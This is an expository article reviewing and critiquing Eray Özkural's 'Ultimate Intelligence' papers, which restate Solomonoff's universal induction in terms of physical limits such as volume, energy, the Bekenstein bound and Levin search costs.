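# Özkural's "Ultimate Intelligence" papers: physical limits of universal induction

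## The three papers and the theory of prediction behind them

"Ultimate Intelligence" is a series of three papers that the computer scientist Eray Özkural wrote between 2015 and 2017. In them, he restates a theory of ideal prediction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, in physical units such as volume, time and energy, to find out how intelligent anything in our universe could be. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, dates the programme to 2014 and credits the physicist Seth Lloyd, who had asked a similar question about the maximum amount of computing a kilogram of matter can do. Özkural planned a book-length treatment.

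He also had a philosophical aim. In *Ultimate Intelligence*, a post to the MAGIC discussion list that January, Özkural (2015) wrote that he had begun the draft to counter "Platonist interpretations of AI" on the list. Platonism here means treating mathematical objects, such as infinite sets or a number with infinitely many patternless digits, as meaningful whether or not anything physical could realise them. Özkural wanted a theory that refers only to finite, physical things. For the same reason he wanted to drop utility functions (scores for how much an agent wants each outcome) from measures of intelligence, though he admitted that he "did not quite accomplish that". He expected the draft to contain many errors, and described it as definitional work, closer to philosophy of AI than to mathematics. That description is fair, since the work depends more on whether his definitions suit their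 purpose than on any difficult proof.

Özkural first submitted the work to ALT-2014, a conference on algorithmic learning theory. In a footnote to the version he posted in January 2015, *Ultimate Intelligence* (2015), he promised to answer the conference's reviewers publicly before submitting it elsewhere. In April he split this working paper in two. Part I, which appeared at the AGI-15 conference on artificial general intelligence, argues that Solomonoff's theory covers every physical process and that physics supplies an objective computer on which to define it. Part II covers the time, volume and energy that learning takes. Özkural gave it a new title and new content in 2016 for AGI-16. In Part III, *Ultimate Intelligence Part III* (2017), he proposes a measure of intelligence and promises more on self-preserving agents in a later publication.

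No Part IV seems to have followed. In *Omega*, Özkural (2018) turned to software design and described an AI architecture that refines an earlier one by Solomonoff. The series has drawn little notice. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, recorded three citations of Part II.

### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's theory is about predicting a sequence of bits. The bits arrive one at a time, and before each one the predictor must give a probability that it will be a 1. An unknown source, written μ, generates each bit with a probability that depends on the bits before it. This setup also covers problems such as classification and weather forecasting, because one can recast them as predicting how a sequence continues.

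Solomonoff treated every computer program as a hypothesis about the data. Fix a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and call it the reference machine, U. Now feed it random input, tossing a coin for every bit. A given program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(−n), so, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain, each extra bit halves a program's weight. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

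P(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. The sum leaves out any program that merely extends another one already in it, so that the same program isn't counted repeatedly with extra bits on the end. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is P(x1)/P(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than one. Solomonoff rescales them to correct this.

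Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. On the reference machine, the program "repeat 01 for ever" takes 12 bits and "print these ten digits, then only ones" takes 20 (both lengths are invented). Both programs fit the data, but the first is 8 bits shorter, so it has 2^8, or 256, times the weight of the second. If these were the only two candidates, the probability that the next bit is a 0 would be 256/257. The full theory does the same with all of the infinitely many programs that fit the data, giving shorter ones more weight.

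The algorithmic complexity of x, written H(x) and often called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A thousand nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them. For a typical random thousand-digit number, no program is much shorter than one that lists the digits.

A source μ also has a complexity, H(μ), which is the length of the shortest program that calculates μ's *probabilities*. This is different from the complexity of the source's output. A fair coin is about as simple as a source can be, since the program only has to return "one half" every time, but a thousand tosses will almost certainly form a string that no program can compress much.

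### The convergence theorem

How good are these predictions? Solomonoff's answer was to compare them with those of someone who knows the source. At each step, take the difference between the probability that algorithmic probability gives to a 1 and the probability that μ gives to it. Square the difference, add up the squares over the whole sequence, and average over the sequences that μ might produce. The convergence theorem, as Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), states it, puts a ceiling on this total that does not depend on how long the sequence is. In terms of complexity the ceiling is approximately

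½ × H(μ) × ln 2

Up to a constant factor, the sum over programs equals a weighted average over sources, in which μ has a weight of about 2^(−H(μ)). So for any string x, P(x) is at least about 2^(−H(μ)) times the probability that μ gave it. If we score each predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, algorithmic probability does worse than μ by at most H(μ) ln 2 over the whole sequence. A gap of d between the two probabilities at one step adds at least 2d² to this difference, on average, so the squared gaps sum to at most half of H(μ) ln 2.

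For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the bound is 0.5 × 100 × 0.693, or about 35. A predictor whose probabilities were off by 0.1 every time would reach that bound in roughly 3,500 predictions, so errors of this size cannot go on indefinitely. The theorem does not determine when the errors will occur. A source can behave simply for a million bits and then change, but the bound already allows for the resulting errors, because a program for such a source has to specify the change and H(μ) includes the bits needed to do so.

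Özkural's papers also give the bound as "roughly" H(μ) ln 2, which for this source is 69 instead of 35. The slip probably comes from Solomonoff's text, where "approximately K ln 2" (K being the complexity) refers to the logarithm before it is halved. The larger figure is right if the squared errors on both symbols are added up, as Rathmanner and Hutter do. An error of 0.1 in the probability of a 1 is also an error of 0.1 in the probability of a 0, so the total doubles. Nothing later in the series depends on the factor of two.

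Özkural makes a bigger overstatement in both the working paper and Part II by saying that the theorem shows Solomonoff induction to have the best generalization performance of all prediction methods. A bound on one method's errors does not rank it against others, and a predictor built for the source in question makes no error at all by this measure. One can prove instead that, on the logarithmic score, Solomonoff induction never falls behind any given computable predictor by more than a constant. This is still remarkable because the constant holds for every sequence, though it can be large.

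All of this requires a computable source, meaning one whose probabilities some program can calculate to any desired precision. Otherwise H(μ) is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption, and add that it can be weakened further, because Solomonoff's predictor does well on an incomputable source if any computable predictor does. In the critical survey *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about the world, and hard to evaluate. In Part I, Özkural tries to settle the question with physics.

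### What the choice of machine costs

Program lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs. The standard reassurance is the invariance theorem. If U₁ and U₂ are both universal, some program s makes U₁ imitate U₂, and so for every string x

H₁(x) ≤ H₂(x) + H₁(s)

where H₁ and H₂ are complexities on the two machines. The extra term is the price of the imitation program, and it is the same for all strings.

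However, a badly suited machine can make the bound much weaker. Suppose the 100-bit source takes 1,000 more bits on such a machine. H(μ) is then 1,100, and the bound on total squared error rises from about 35 to about 381. The difference hardly matters over a billion predictions, but over 300 predictions the new bound guarantees nothing, because no squared error can exceed 1 and so the total can't exceed 300 anyway.

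The damage also has no upper limit. For any string, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is a single bit, because someone could have built the string into the hardware. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as a philosophical nuisance and assume that "natural" machines can imitate one another with short programs. They concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural", and that choosing the most natural machine as the standard would be circular. Sterkenburg, who is harsher, grants that for two machines fixed in advance, the complexity *per symbol* of a sequence becomes the same on both as the sequence grows. But for a given sequence, the gap between two machines chosen afterwards can be any size, and even with the machines fixed, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

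Solomonoff came to see this freedom as useful. A researcher who knows something about the problem can give the relevant concepts short codes on the reference machine, which lowers both H(μ) and the expected error. Özkural accepts that prior knowledge has to enter somewhere, but he wants the machine to be objective. He notes that LISP seems a more natural choice than C++, asks in what exact sense it is better, and eventually proposes the universe as the reference machine.

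### An ideal that no computer can reach

Calculating P(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will ever print x. Some programs print x only after a very long time, others run forever without printing it, and no general procedure can tell the two apart. This is the halting problem. A computer can still run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight to a total when it prints x. The total never falls, and it approaches P(x).

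Özkural concludes that one can approximate the ideal as closely as one likes in the limit. This is correct for P(x), but predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals, and both keep changing as the computation runs. Sterkenburg proves that no procedure can approach these ratios steadily from below. The approximations eventually converge to the right value, but more computation can make them temporarily worse, and nobody can tell from the approximations themselves how far off they are.

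A cleverer algorithm would not help, because no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that defeats it by computing its probabilities at every step and choosing a bit to which it gives at most one half. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Hilary Putnam devised the original version of this argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

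In a 2009 abstract, reproduced in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff held that the theory's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Practical methods do draw on the theory. Context tree weighting, for example, averages efficiently over a large but restricted family of models, with more weight on the simpler ones. But the guarantee for *all* computable sources holds only for the ideal predictor, and it is lost under any rule a machine could follow for when to stop calculating and announce a prediction. This complicates a programme about physical limits, because Özkural's theorems describe a predictor that, on his own physicalist terms, cannot exist, and any machine in the universe will be an approximation with weaker guarantees.

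### From sequences to questions and answers

Parts II and III rest mainly on a later form of the theory, operator induction, in which the data are pairs of questions and answers. The questions might be descriptions of mushrooms and the answers "edible" or "poisonous". A hypothesis is now a program O that takes a question q and gives a probability O(a|q) to each possible answer a. After n pairs, the weight of the j-th hypothesis is

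ψ(j) = 2^(−|O_j|) × O_j(a₁|q₁) × O_j(a₂|q₂) × … × O_j(aₙ|qₙ)

The first factor is smaller for longer programs, and the others are larger for programs that gave high probability to the answers that occurred. The system answers a new question by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions.

Suppose a 10-bit program gives every observed answer a probability of one half, and a 20-bit program gives every one a probability of 1. After five pairs, their weights are 2^(−15) and 2^(−20), so the shorter program leads. The weights are equal after ten pairs, and after twenty the longer program's weight is 1,024 times greater. Its better predictions have then outweighed its extra length, without anyone having to decide in advance how much evidence a more complicated theory needs.

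The sum of all the weights is the goodness of fit, Ψ = ψ(1) + ψ(2) + …. The full sum is infinite, so Solomonoff defines the practical problem as finding, in the time available, a set of programs whose weights add up to as much as possible. The convergence theorem still applies. If k is the complexity of the process that produces the answers, the expected squared errors, summed over every symbol of every answer, total less than k ln 2. The bound has no factor of one half here because the sum includes all the symbols. Solomonoff himself asks what happens if a system that has mastered algebra suddenly gets questions about linguistics. He replies that a process able to answer both has a much longer description, so k was larger all along and the bound allows for the new mistakes.

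Özkural considers this version very important and calls it a model of a universal problem solver, as hard to implement as human-level AI. His example is a system that has seen the solution to every mathematics and physics problem in the literature, and whose user then asks it for a theory uniting quantum mechanics with general relativity. The bound applies to such a system in principle, but it limits only the total error over a whole series of questions, so the answer to any single question, including that one, could still be badly wrong.

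## Whether physics makes universal prediction complete and objective

Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies only to computable sources, and its bound depends on the reference machine. In Part I, Özkural argues that physics removes both limitations. He says the theory is complete because every source in the universe is computable, and objective because the universe itself can serve as the reference machine.

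### Four arguments for completeness

Özkural is right that randomness in nature is compatible with the first claim. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for the result of a measurement, but universal induction needs only a program that calculates those probabilities. Only a probability that no program could calculate would be a problem for the claim, and he gives four reasons to think that physics contains none.

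Özkural begins with the wave function, which describes the state of a quantum system and determines the probabilities of what an observer will see. Finitely many numbers specify the wave function of a finite system. It also evolves unitarily, meaning that the probabilities always add up to one, and he infers that a computable source stays computable. But a finite list of numbers can contain infinite information if one of the numbers has endless patternless digits. The state of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, depends on an angle θ, and a measurement gives a 1 with probability sin²θ. Nothing in quantum mechanics restricts θ to computable values. Unitarity doesn't guarantee computability either, because a rotation by an uncomputable angle is also unitary.

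The next argument relies on simulation. Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that a universal quantum computer can simulate any quantum system whose interactions are local. An ordinary computer can simulate the quantum computer, though very slowly, so it can calculate the probabilities too. This is the best of the four arguments because it deals with how physical systems behave over time. However, someone has to give the simulator the system's initial state and the strengths of its forces as digits. The argument therefore establishes that a suitable program exists for any chosen precision and duration, but not that one program works for every precision, which is what "computable" means.

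The other two arguments rest on entropy. The Bekenstein bound, which came out of the study of black holes, says that a system with total energy E inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy S of at most

S ≤ 2πkRE / (ħc)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter inside a sphere of radius 10 centimetres, this comes to about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. Özkural treats the bound as a physical version of the statement that H(μ) is finite. He then extends the point to everything we could ever observe, because cosmologists estimate that the observable universe has finite entropy as well. He concludes that the universal applicability of the convergence theorem "has been physically proven".

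Even if finite entropy did imply finite complexity, the guarantee could be very weak. For a source with a complexity of 2.6 × 10^42 bits, the theorem allows a total squared error of about 9 × 10^41. A machine that had made a billion predictions every second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10^26, too few for the theorem to limit its error.

### A coin with an uncomputable bias

Finite entropy does not imply finite complexity, though. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread, while H(μ) measures how long a program must be to calculate their probabilities. For example, number all possible programs and let θ be the number between 0 and 1 whose k-th binary digit is 1 if the k-th program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. No program can calculate θ, because it would solve the halting problem. If a coin lands heads with probability θ, each toss has an entropy of at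 most one bit, but H(μ) is infinite, so the convergence theorem gives no guarantee. Almost every number between 0 and 1 is uncomputable, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers.

Özkural answers a related objection in Part II. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested that the probabilities of physical sources might be computable only in the limit, meaning that a program's estimates eventually settle on the right value but nobody can tell when. The coin is an example, because a program can start with all digits at 0 and change each one to 1 when the corresponding program halts. Özkural replies that such a source could have a random distribution and so contain infinite information, contradicting Part I, and that the source would eventually run out of energy.

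The first half of this reply is circular, because it relies on the argument in Part I to which the coin is a counterexample. The Bekenstein bound limits how many states of a system an observer could in principle tell apart, but the coin does not store the digits of θ in such states. The digits appear only in the long-run frequency of heads. Each further binary digit takes about four times as many tosses to find, so twenty digits take about a trillion tosses. The remark about energy is true, but it shows only that a physical coin will never reveal more than a finite number of digits.

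Özkural has a better defence elsewhere in Part I, where he says that the theory could be incomplete only if hypercomputers, machines that compute what no ordinary program can, were possible. Anyone who could toss this coin indefinitely could work out θ and find out which programs halt, so ruling out hypercomputers does rule out the coin. But this defence assumes that hypercomputers are impossible, and the entropy arguments add nothing to it. He could also say that digits of θ that no experiment will ever reveal have no physical meaning. That would fit his opposition to Platonism, but it is a philosophical view about what is real, and no measurement supports it over the alternative.

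A weaker claim holds without any of this. Poland and Hutter (2006) prove in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* that, for biases between 1/4 and 3/4, predicting with a slightly wrong bias θ′ instead of the true bias θ adds at most (8/3)(θ − θ′)² to the expected logarithmic loss per toss. If θ′ is within 1/√N of θ, the expected added loss over N tosses is therefore at most 8/3, however large N is. Writing down a bias to that precision takes about ½ log₂ N bits, or about 10 bits for a million tosses and 20 for a trillion.

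A short program with a rounded bias therefore predicts almost as well as the true one, and Solomonoff's predictor does almost as well as the short program. Over a million tosses, the predictor's total squared error is at most half of (10 × 0.693 + 2.67), or about 4.8, plus a constant for the rest of the program. Rathmanner and Hutter get a similar result without rounding. They use Laplace's rule of succession, which after s heads in n tosses gives the next head a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule is simple and computable and does well for any bias, so Solomonoff's predictor does too. The bound on total error now grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses, N, instead of staying fixed, but the average error per toss still shrinks towards zero.

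So Solomonoff's predictor works well if short programs closely approximate the relevant part of the universe for as long as we want to predict it, even if the universe isn't computable. The success of physics is good evidence that they do, and the Bekenstein bound is hardly relevant.

### Predictors are physical too

If every physical process is computable, no device can run Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor exactly. A device that did would be a hypercomputer, and its existence would refute Part I. The theory can therefore be complete in Özkural's sense only in a universe where no device can run the predictor exactly.

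In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) found a limit that would apply even to hypercomputers. He considers the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on this set. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, and the conclusion function Y gives its final yes-or-no answer. The device infers a feature of the world if, for each value the feature could have, there is a setup such that, in every history with that setup, the device correctly answers whether the feature has that value.

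Every device has some yes-or-no question it cannot answer correctly. One example is "Will this device answer no?", since either answer would be wrong. Wolpert gives a version about the outside world. Under the laws of physics, all the states of the universe in which a computer's display reads "yes" at noon evolve into some set of states at midnight. If the computer is asked at noon whether the universe at midnight will be outside that set, it cannot answer correctly, however fast it is and however much it knows, even if its programmer has put the right answer into its memory.

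This counts against the working paper's claim that Solomonoff induction is satisfactory for "all possible physical prediction problems", because some of those problems involve the predictor itself. It does not contradict the convergence theorem, which is about average error and assumes a source that behaves the same way whatever the predictor does. If a source reacts to the output of an uncomputable predictor, the source may be uncomputable too, and the theorem no longer covers it.

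### Measuring complexity by volume

Özkural's route to objectivity is to replace the length of a program with the size of a machine. Every bit of a program takes up space somewhere, he reasons, so volume is the physical counterpart of length. The physical message complexity of a message x is

C(x) = the smallest volume V(M) of any physical machine M that emits x

Özkural suggests imagining a sealed machine that carries its own energy and emits photons towards a sensor, which reads a photon as 1 and the absence of one as 0. Part I defines a prior that gives each machine a weight proportional to e^(−λV), where V is its volume and λ is a positive constant. The probability of x is the share of the total weight that belongs to machines whose message begins with x. Özkural also defines variants that use the energy a machine needs, or its action (energy multiplied by time), instead of its volume.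 In Part II he calls the energy measure probably the most important of them.

These definitions don't require choosing a programming language, but they do require choosing a unit of volume. Özkural describes λ = 1 as unbiased, but λ is a number *per unit of volume*, so what λ = 1 means depends on the unit. Suppose two machines emit the same data and one is a cubic nanometre larger. If the unit is a cubic nanometre, the smaller machine gets e, or about 2.7, times the weight of the larger. If it is a cubic metre, the weights are practically equal. Physics suggests a natural unit, the Planck volume, but a cubic nanometre contains about 2.4 × 10^77 of those. The larger machine then gets practically no weight, because the ratio is e^(2.4 × 10^77), far greater than any ratio produced by switching between two ordinary programming languages.

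The scale also determines whether the prior favours simplicity at all. Suppose a machine can hold one bit per cubic nanometre, so that there are about 2^V possible machines with a volume of V cubic nanometres. Their total weight is proportional to 2^V × e^(−λV), or e^((0.69 − λ)V). Small machines have most of the weight if λ is above 0.69 per cubic nanometre, but the largest machines have most of it if λ is below that. Solomonoff avoids this problem by not letting one program be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight of all programs at or below one. Özkural drops that condition, arguing that the sum must be finite because no machine can be larger than the observable universe. The sum is finite, but for small λ, most of it comes from machines nearly as large as the universe.

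What counts as emitting a message is also a choice. A warm rock gives off photons continually, and a sensor with suitable timing and colour filters could read almost any short message in them. V(M) does not include the sensor, its clock or the rule for turning detections into bits, yet these affect which messages have a low V(M). Choosing them partly replaces the choice of reference machine.

Özkural's other hope was to get rid of the constants that clutter the usual theory. There, the complexity of a pair of messages equals the complexity of the first, plus that of the second given the first, plus a constant for the code that joins the two programs. Özkural asserts that for physical machines the constant vanishes:

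C(x, y) = C(x) + C(y|x)

His reason is that one machine can emit a photon and another can sense it with nothing in between. He gives no proof, and the equation conflicts with his own remark that even the smallest device able to emit a single bit would probably be quite large. If that basic hardware has volume v, and unrelated messages x and y need additional volumes a and b, the right-hand side is (v + a) + (v + b). But one machine could emit both messages with the same power supply and emitter, in a volume of about v + a + b. The equation is then wrong by v, a constant of the sort he wanted to remove.

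### Prior knowledge and perverse machines

In a passage that Özkural quotes, Solomonoff recalls that he once looked for an objective machine himself, thought he had found one, and realised he "had no use for it at all". A machine that everyone had to share could not reflect a researcher's prior knowledge. To solve this, Özkural keeps the machine fixed and puts the knowledge in a separate "memory bank". Predictions are then conditional on its contents.

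Formally, this works. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two similar methods, giving the machine the background knowledge as an extra input or placing it before the data, and find the two nearly equivalent in theory. They also point out that with enough background knowledge, the choice of machine hardly affects the predictions. The separation is also useful because other people can inspect the memory bank and argue about it. But a bank can contain arbitrary programs as well as past observations, including a program that imitates a badly chosen machine. Özkural accepts that "subjectivity is thus retained". He also accepts that everyday problems require a bank full of relevant knowledge, because the universe is the lowest-level computer there is and describing anything large on it from scratch would be infeasible. In practice, then, predictions would depend mostly on what is in the bank.

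Fixing the machine still rules out perverse alternatives. Özkural reports an objection by the philosopher Panu Raatikainen, who constructed bizarre numberings of the computable functions and argued that no way of representing those functions is privileged. Özkural replies that physics privileges some representations, because a bizarre machine contains a lot of useless information that takes up space, and an infinite reshuffling would not fit into the observable universe.

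Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example that shows what the reply achieves. Suppose a million coin tosses produce a string s. On an ordinary universal machine, s has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s whenever its input begins with a 0, and otherwise ignores the first bit and behaves like the ordinary machine. It is also universal, but it gives s a probability of more than one half. The two machines are equally acceptable in the abstract theory, but the second has to physically store a million extra bits, so Özkural's criterion correctly rejects it. The criterion would not help much in choosing between two compact machines that each suit different problems.

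Müller himself tried to reject such machines by purely mathematical means. The second machine can imitate the first after reading a single bit, while the first needs all million bits of s to imitate the second. Perhaps unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to imitate. Müller imagined a random walk among universal machines. Each step feeds the current machine a random bit and moves to the machine it behaves like from then on, allowing only moves that lead to universal machines. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the fraction of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was. He proved that the walk never settles, because there is an endless chain of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches one, and the walk can follow this chain forever without returning. He compares the chain to a computer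 virus that keeps making slightly modified copies of itself.

For some restricted sets of machines, the walk does settle. But if we relabel the outputs of all the machines in such a set in the same computable way, we get another set that works equally well and gives different probabilities to the same strings. Müller interprets this physically. To describe the state of a gas as a string of bits, one can list the positions of the particles before their velocities or the other way round, and the string's complexity depends on the order. He argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must run into this ambiguity.

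That last step is an argument, not a theorem, and Özkural has a partial answer to it, because some relabellings need more hardware than others. However, his definition counts only the hardware inside the emitting machine, so anyone can relabel the messages at the sensor without adding to the count. To answer the argument fully, he would have to include the sensor in the volume and then explain why its output means one message and not another.

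Wolpert offers another way to get objectivity from physics. He defines an "inference complexity", which measures how hard it is for a device to answer a question about the world. He says this measure is free of arbitrariness because a universe can contain at most one "strong" inference device, his analogue of a universal computer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) shows that no two devices can strongly infer each other, so at most one can strongly infer all the rest. This would single out a device, if one existed, but it would not determine how much weight to give a hypothesis before seeing the data.

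Two common defences of Solomonoff's theory conflict with each other. The first is that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run, because predictors based on different machines almost always come to agree as the data accumulate. The second is that although these predictors are uncomputable, we can approximate them. By Putnam's argument, for every computable approximation there is a computable sequence that it never learns. A different approximation may learn that sequence and become almost certain of every bit, so the two will disagree forever. We could insist on approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would be a substantive assumption about the world, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

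This dilemma makes an objective machine more valuable to Özkural, since all the predictors he cares about are physical and he cannot count on them to agree eventually. But he would also need an objective method of approximation, because two devices could use the same reference machine, approximate it by different methods, and never agree.

The opposite strategy is to choose no machine and give up every prediction that depends on the choice. Müller takes this approach in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), a debate about his theory, which McQueen rejects. In this theory an observer's momentary state is a string of bits, algorithmic probability gives the chances for the next bit, and the physical world is not fundamental. Müller counts only predictions that hold for every universal machine. These mainly concern long strings, and he admits that "long" has no exact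 definition, though he thinks physicists manage well enough with similarly vague conditions elsewhere. His rule avoids the need to defend a particular machine, but it gives few predictions when data are scarce, which is the case for which Özkural wanted an objective machine.

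## The time and energy needed to learn from scratch

The convergence theorem limits a predictor's errors but not the amount of computing it needs. In Part II, Özkural estimates how much time, volume and energy a machine needs to learn a source with no prior knowledge of it. He concludes that all three grow exponentially with the source's complexity, H(μ).

### Levin search

The estimate relies on an algorithm that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin search looks for a program that solves a given problem, provided we can recognise a solution. It runs all programs in parallel, because some run forever and would block the rest if they were tried one at a time. Each program p gets a share 2^(−|p|) of the total time, where |p| is its length in bits. A program that needs t steps therefore finishes once the total reaches t × 2^|p|. If the computer works in rounds and doubles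 the total each time, it overshoots by a factor of two at most.

Solomonoff called t × 2^|p| the conceptual jump size. For a 30-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, it is about 10^12. Adding ten bits to the program makes it about a thousand times larger.

To apply this to learning, Özkural takes the program we want, π\*, to be the shortest one that calculates the source's probabilities exactly. Its length is H(μ). He calls its running time, L(μ), the stochastic logical depth of the source, extending a measure that the physicist Charles Bennett had defined for strings. A fair coin is shallow because its program returns "one half" at once. A source that follows a detailed weather simulation might have a fairly short program that runs for days. According to Özkural, the time t(μ) needed to learn the source satisfies

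L(μ) × 2^H(μ) ≤ t(μ) ≤ L(μ) × 2^(H(μ)+1)

He shortens this to the statement that t(μ) grows as 2^H(μ), which is true only among sources with the same L(μ).

The left-hand inequality is wrong, because the search may find a longer program that runs faster. Suppose π\* has 100 bits and takes 10^12 steps, while a 110-bit program does the same job in 1,000 steps. The longer program's jump size is about a million times smaller, so the search finds it first. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, states Levin's bound in terms of the fastest program that *finds* a solution, counting the time to check it. That program needn't be the solution. If a short learning routine can build a good model from the data, the search time depends on the length of the routine, however long the model is.

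Levin designed his search for problems whose solutions a computer can check. If the source is deterministic, the computer can compare a program's output with the data. But if the source is random, no finite amount of data proves that a program has the probabilities exactly right, so the search has no test for when to stop. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), Hutter removed both the large multiplying factor and the need for checkable solutions. His algorithm takes about five times as long as the fastest program that provably does the job within a provable time, plus overheads. An exponential term remains, because one overhead grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

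### From time to energy

Özkural next replaces time with the volume of computation, which is the space a computation occupies multiplied by how long it occupies it, in cubic metre-seconds. A Turing machine is a simple model computer that writes symbols in the cells of a tape. If it uses one more cell at every step, then after t steps it has occupied 1 + 2 + … + t = t(t + 1)/2 units, or 500,500 after 1,000 steps. Levin search can allocate volume instead of time. The volume needed to learn μ is then at most L^V(μ) × 2^(H(μ)+1), where L^V(μ) is the volume of a single run of π\*.

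To bring in energy, Özkural models a computation as a network of operations, memory cells and connections. Each of these takes up the same unit of volume and uses the same unit of energy, so energy is proportional to volume by construction. He requires the computation to be self-contained, with no power cord or internet connection, and adds the energy in the machine's own mass, given by Einstein's formula E = mc². The result is Theorem 1, which he calls a "black-hole equation", although gravity does not appear in it. It amounts to

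E(μ) ≤ [d_e × L^V(μ) + d_m × c² × S(μ)] × 2^(H(μ)+1)

E(μ) is the total energy needed to learn the source. Inside the brackets, d_e is the energy used per unit of volume of computation, d_m is the machine's mass per cubic metre, c is the speed of light, and S(μ) is the most space that π\* occupies at any moment.

The formula includes the energy of the machine's mass again for every trial. For a one-kilogram computer and a 100-bit source, the total includes the energy in more than 10^30 kilograms, over half the mass of the Sun, even though every trial can reuse the same kilogram. This is easy to miss because Özkural uses one symbol for both the energy of a single run and the energy of the whole search. Theorem 1 still holds as an upper bound, but moving the mass term outside the multiplication would give a much lower valid bound.

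Part II also defines an energy-bounded complexity,

H_E(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ E(p) for any program p that prints x

where E(p) is the energy that p uses. By this measure, ten extra bits of program are worth having if they cut the energy by a factor of more than 1,024. This is a better guide to the cost of a search than H(μ), because it allows for longer programs that are cheaper to run. It also avoids the trouble with units in Part I's prior. Measuring energy in ergs instead of joules adds about 23 bits to the complexity of every string, so the ranking stays the same.

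### Does every operation cost energy?

Theorem 1 assumes that a computer spends a fixed amount of energy on each operation. Physics sets a minimum only for operations that erase information, so swapping 0 and 1, for example, has no minimum. The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961 that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules, according to Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025). Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), rejects John von Neumann's earlier speculation that every logical operation requires this much energy.

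In 1973 Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only such reversible operations. It can record its steps, copy the answer, and then run backwards to clear the record. A reversible computer could therefore run a program, find that it fails, and undo the run before trying the next. The search would still take exponentially long, but the heat would not have to grow with the number of failures.

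Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2019), in *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines*, found that even the successful run need not release much heat. They describe an idealised universal machine on which a program p with output y releases heat of

kT ln 2 × (|p| − H(y))

up to a constant. For the shortest program that prints y, the difference in brackets is zero. Its heat stays below a fixed limit, however complex the output and however many steps an ordinary computer would need. Özkural's assumption that the energy is proportional to the volume of the computation is therefore not a law of physics.

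The result doesn't mean that learning takes no energy. The average heat over random programs on this machine is infinite, and a search has to run many programs besides the shortest. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also show that the more information a machine loses, the more heat it must release or the more complex it must be, if it is a machine that someone could actually build. The information lost is the number of bits needed to recover the input from the output. Erasing a random million-bit string, for example, releases about a million times kT ln 2 of heat, unless the designer has in effect built the string into the machine.

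Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, prove a version of Landauer's principle that applies to individual physical states instead of probability distributions. They also consider the effect of the choice of reference machine. Even if two machines needed 12-gigabyte programs to imitate each other, the entropy of any system would differ between them by at most 10^(−12) joules per kelvin, which is negligible for everyday objects. The choice matters far more in Theorem 1, because H(μ) is in the exponent. If π\* is 20 bits longer on one machine than on another, the energy bound is about a million times larger.

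Noise partly justifies the assumption of constant energy per step. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) point out in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that every real computer makes errors, and that correcting them means pushing disorder out into the environment. If each step goes wrong with a small probability ε, the disorder comes to about ε log₂(1/ε) bits per step. With one error in a million steps, correction takes at least 6 × 10^(−26) joules per step at room temperature. That is over a billion times less than the 10^(−16) joules that a modern transistor uses, but the total grows with the number of steps. An exponentially long search on a noisy machine therefore needs exponentially more energy, as Özkural says, though the energy per step could be extremely small.

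### The physical limits that Özkural quotes

Özkural does not derive any thermodynamic limits himself. He quotes Landauer's correctly but never uses it in a proof, and he misstates two others.

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy can pass through at most 2E/h distinguishable states per second in a long calculation, where h is Planck's constant. An extra joule therefore adds at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second. Özkural gives the limit as 3.32 × 10^33 operations per joule and treats it as a limit on energy efficiency. But the computer doesn't use this energy up, so with the same joule it could perform 3 × 10^33 operations in a second or about 10^41 in a year.

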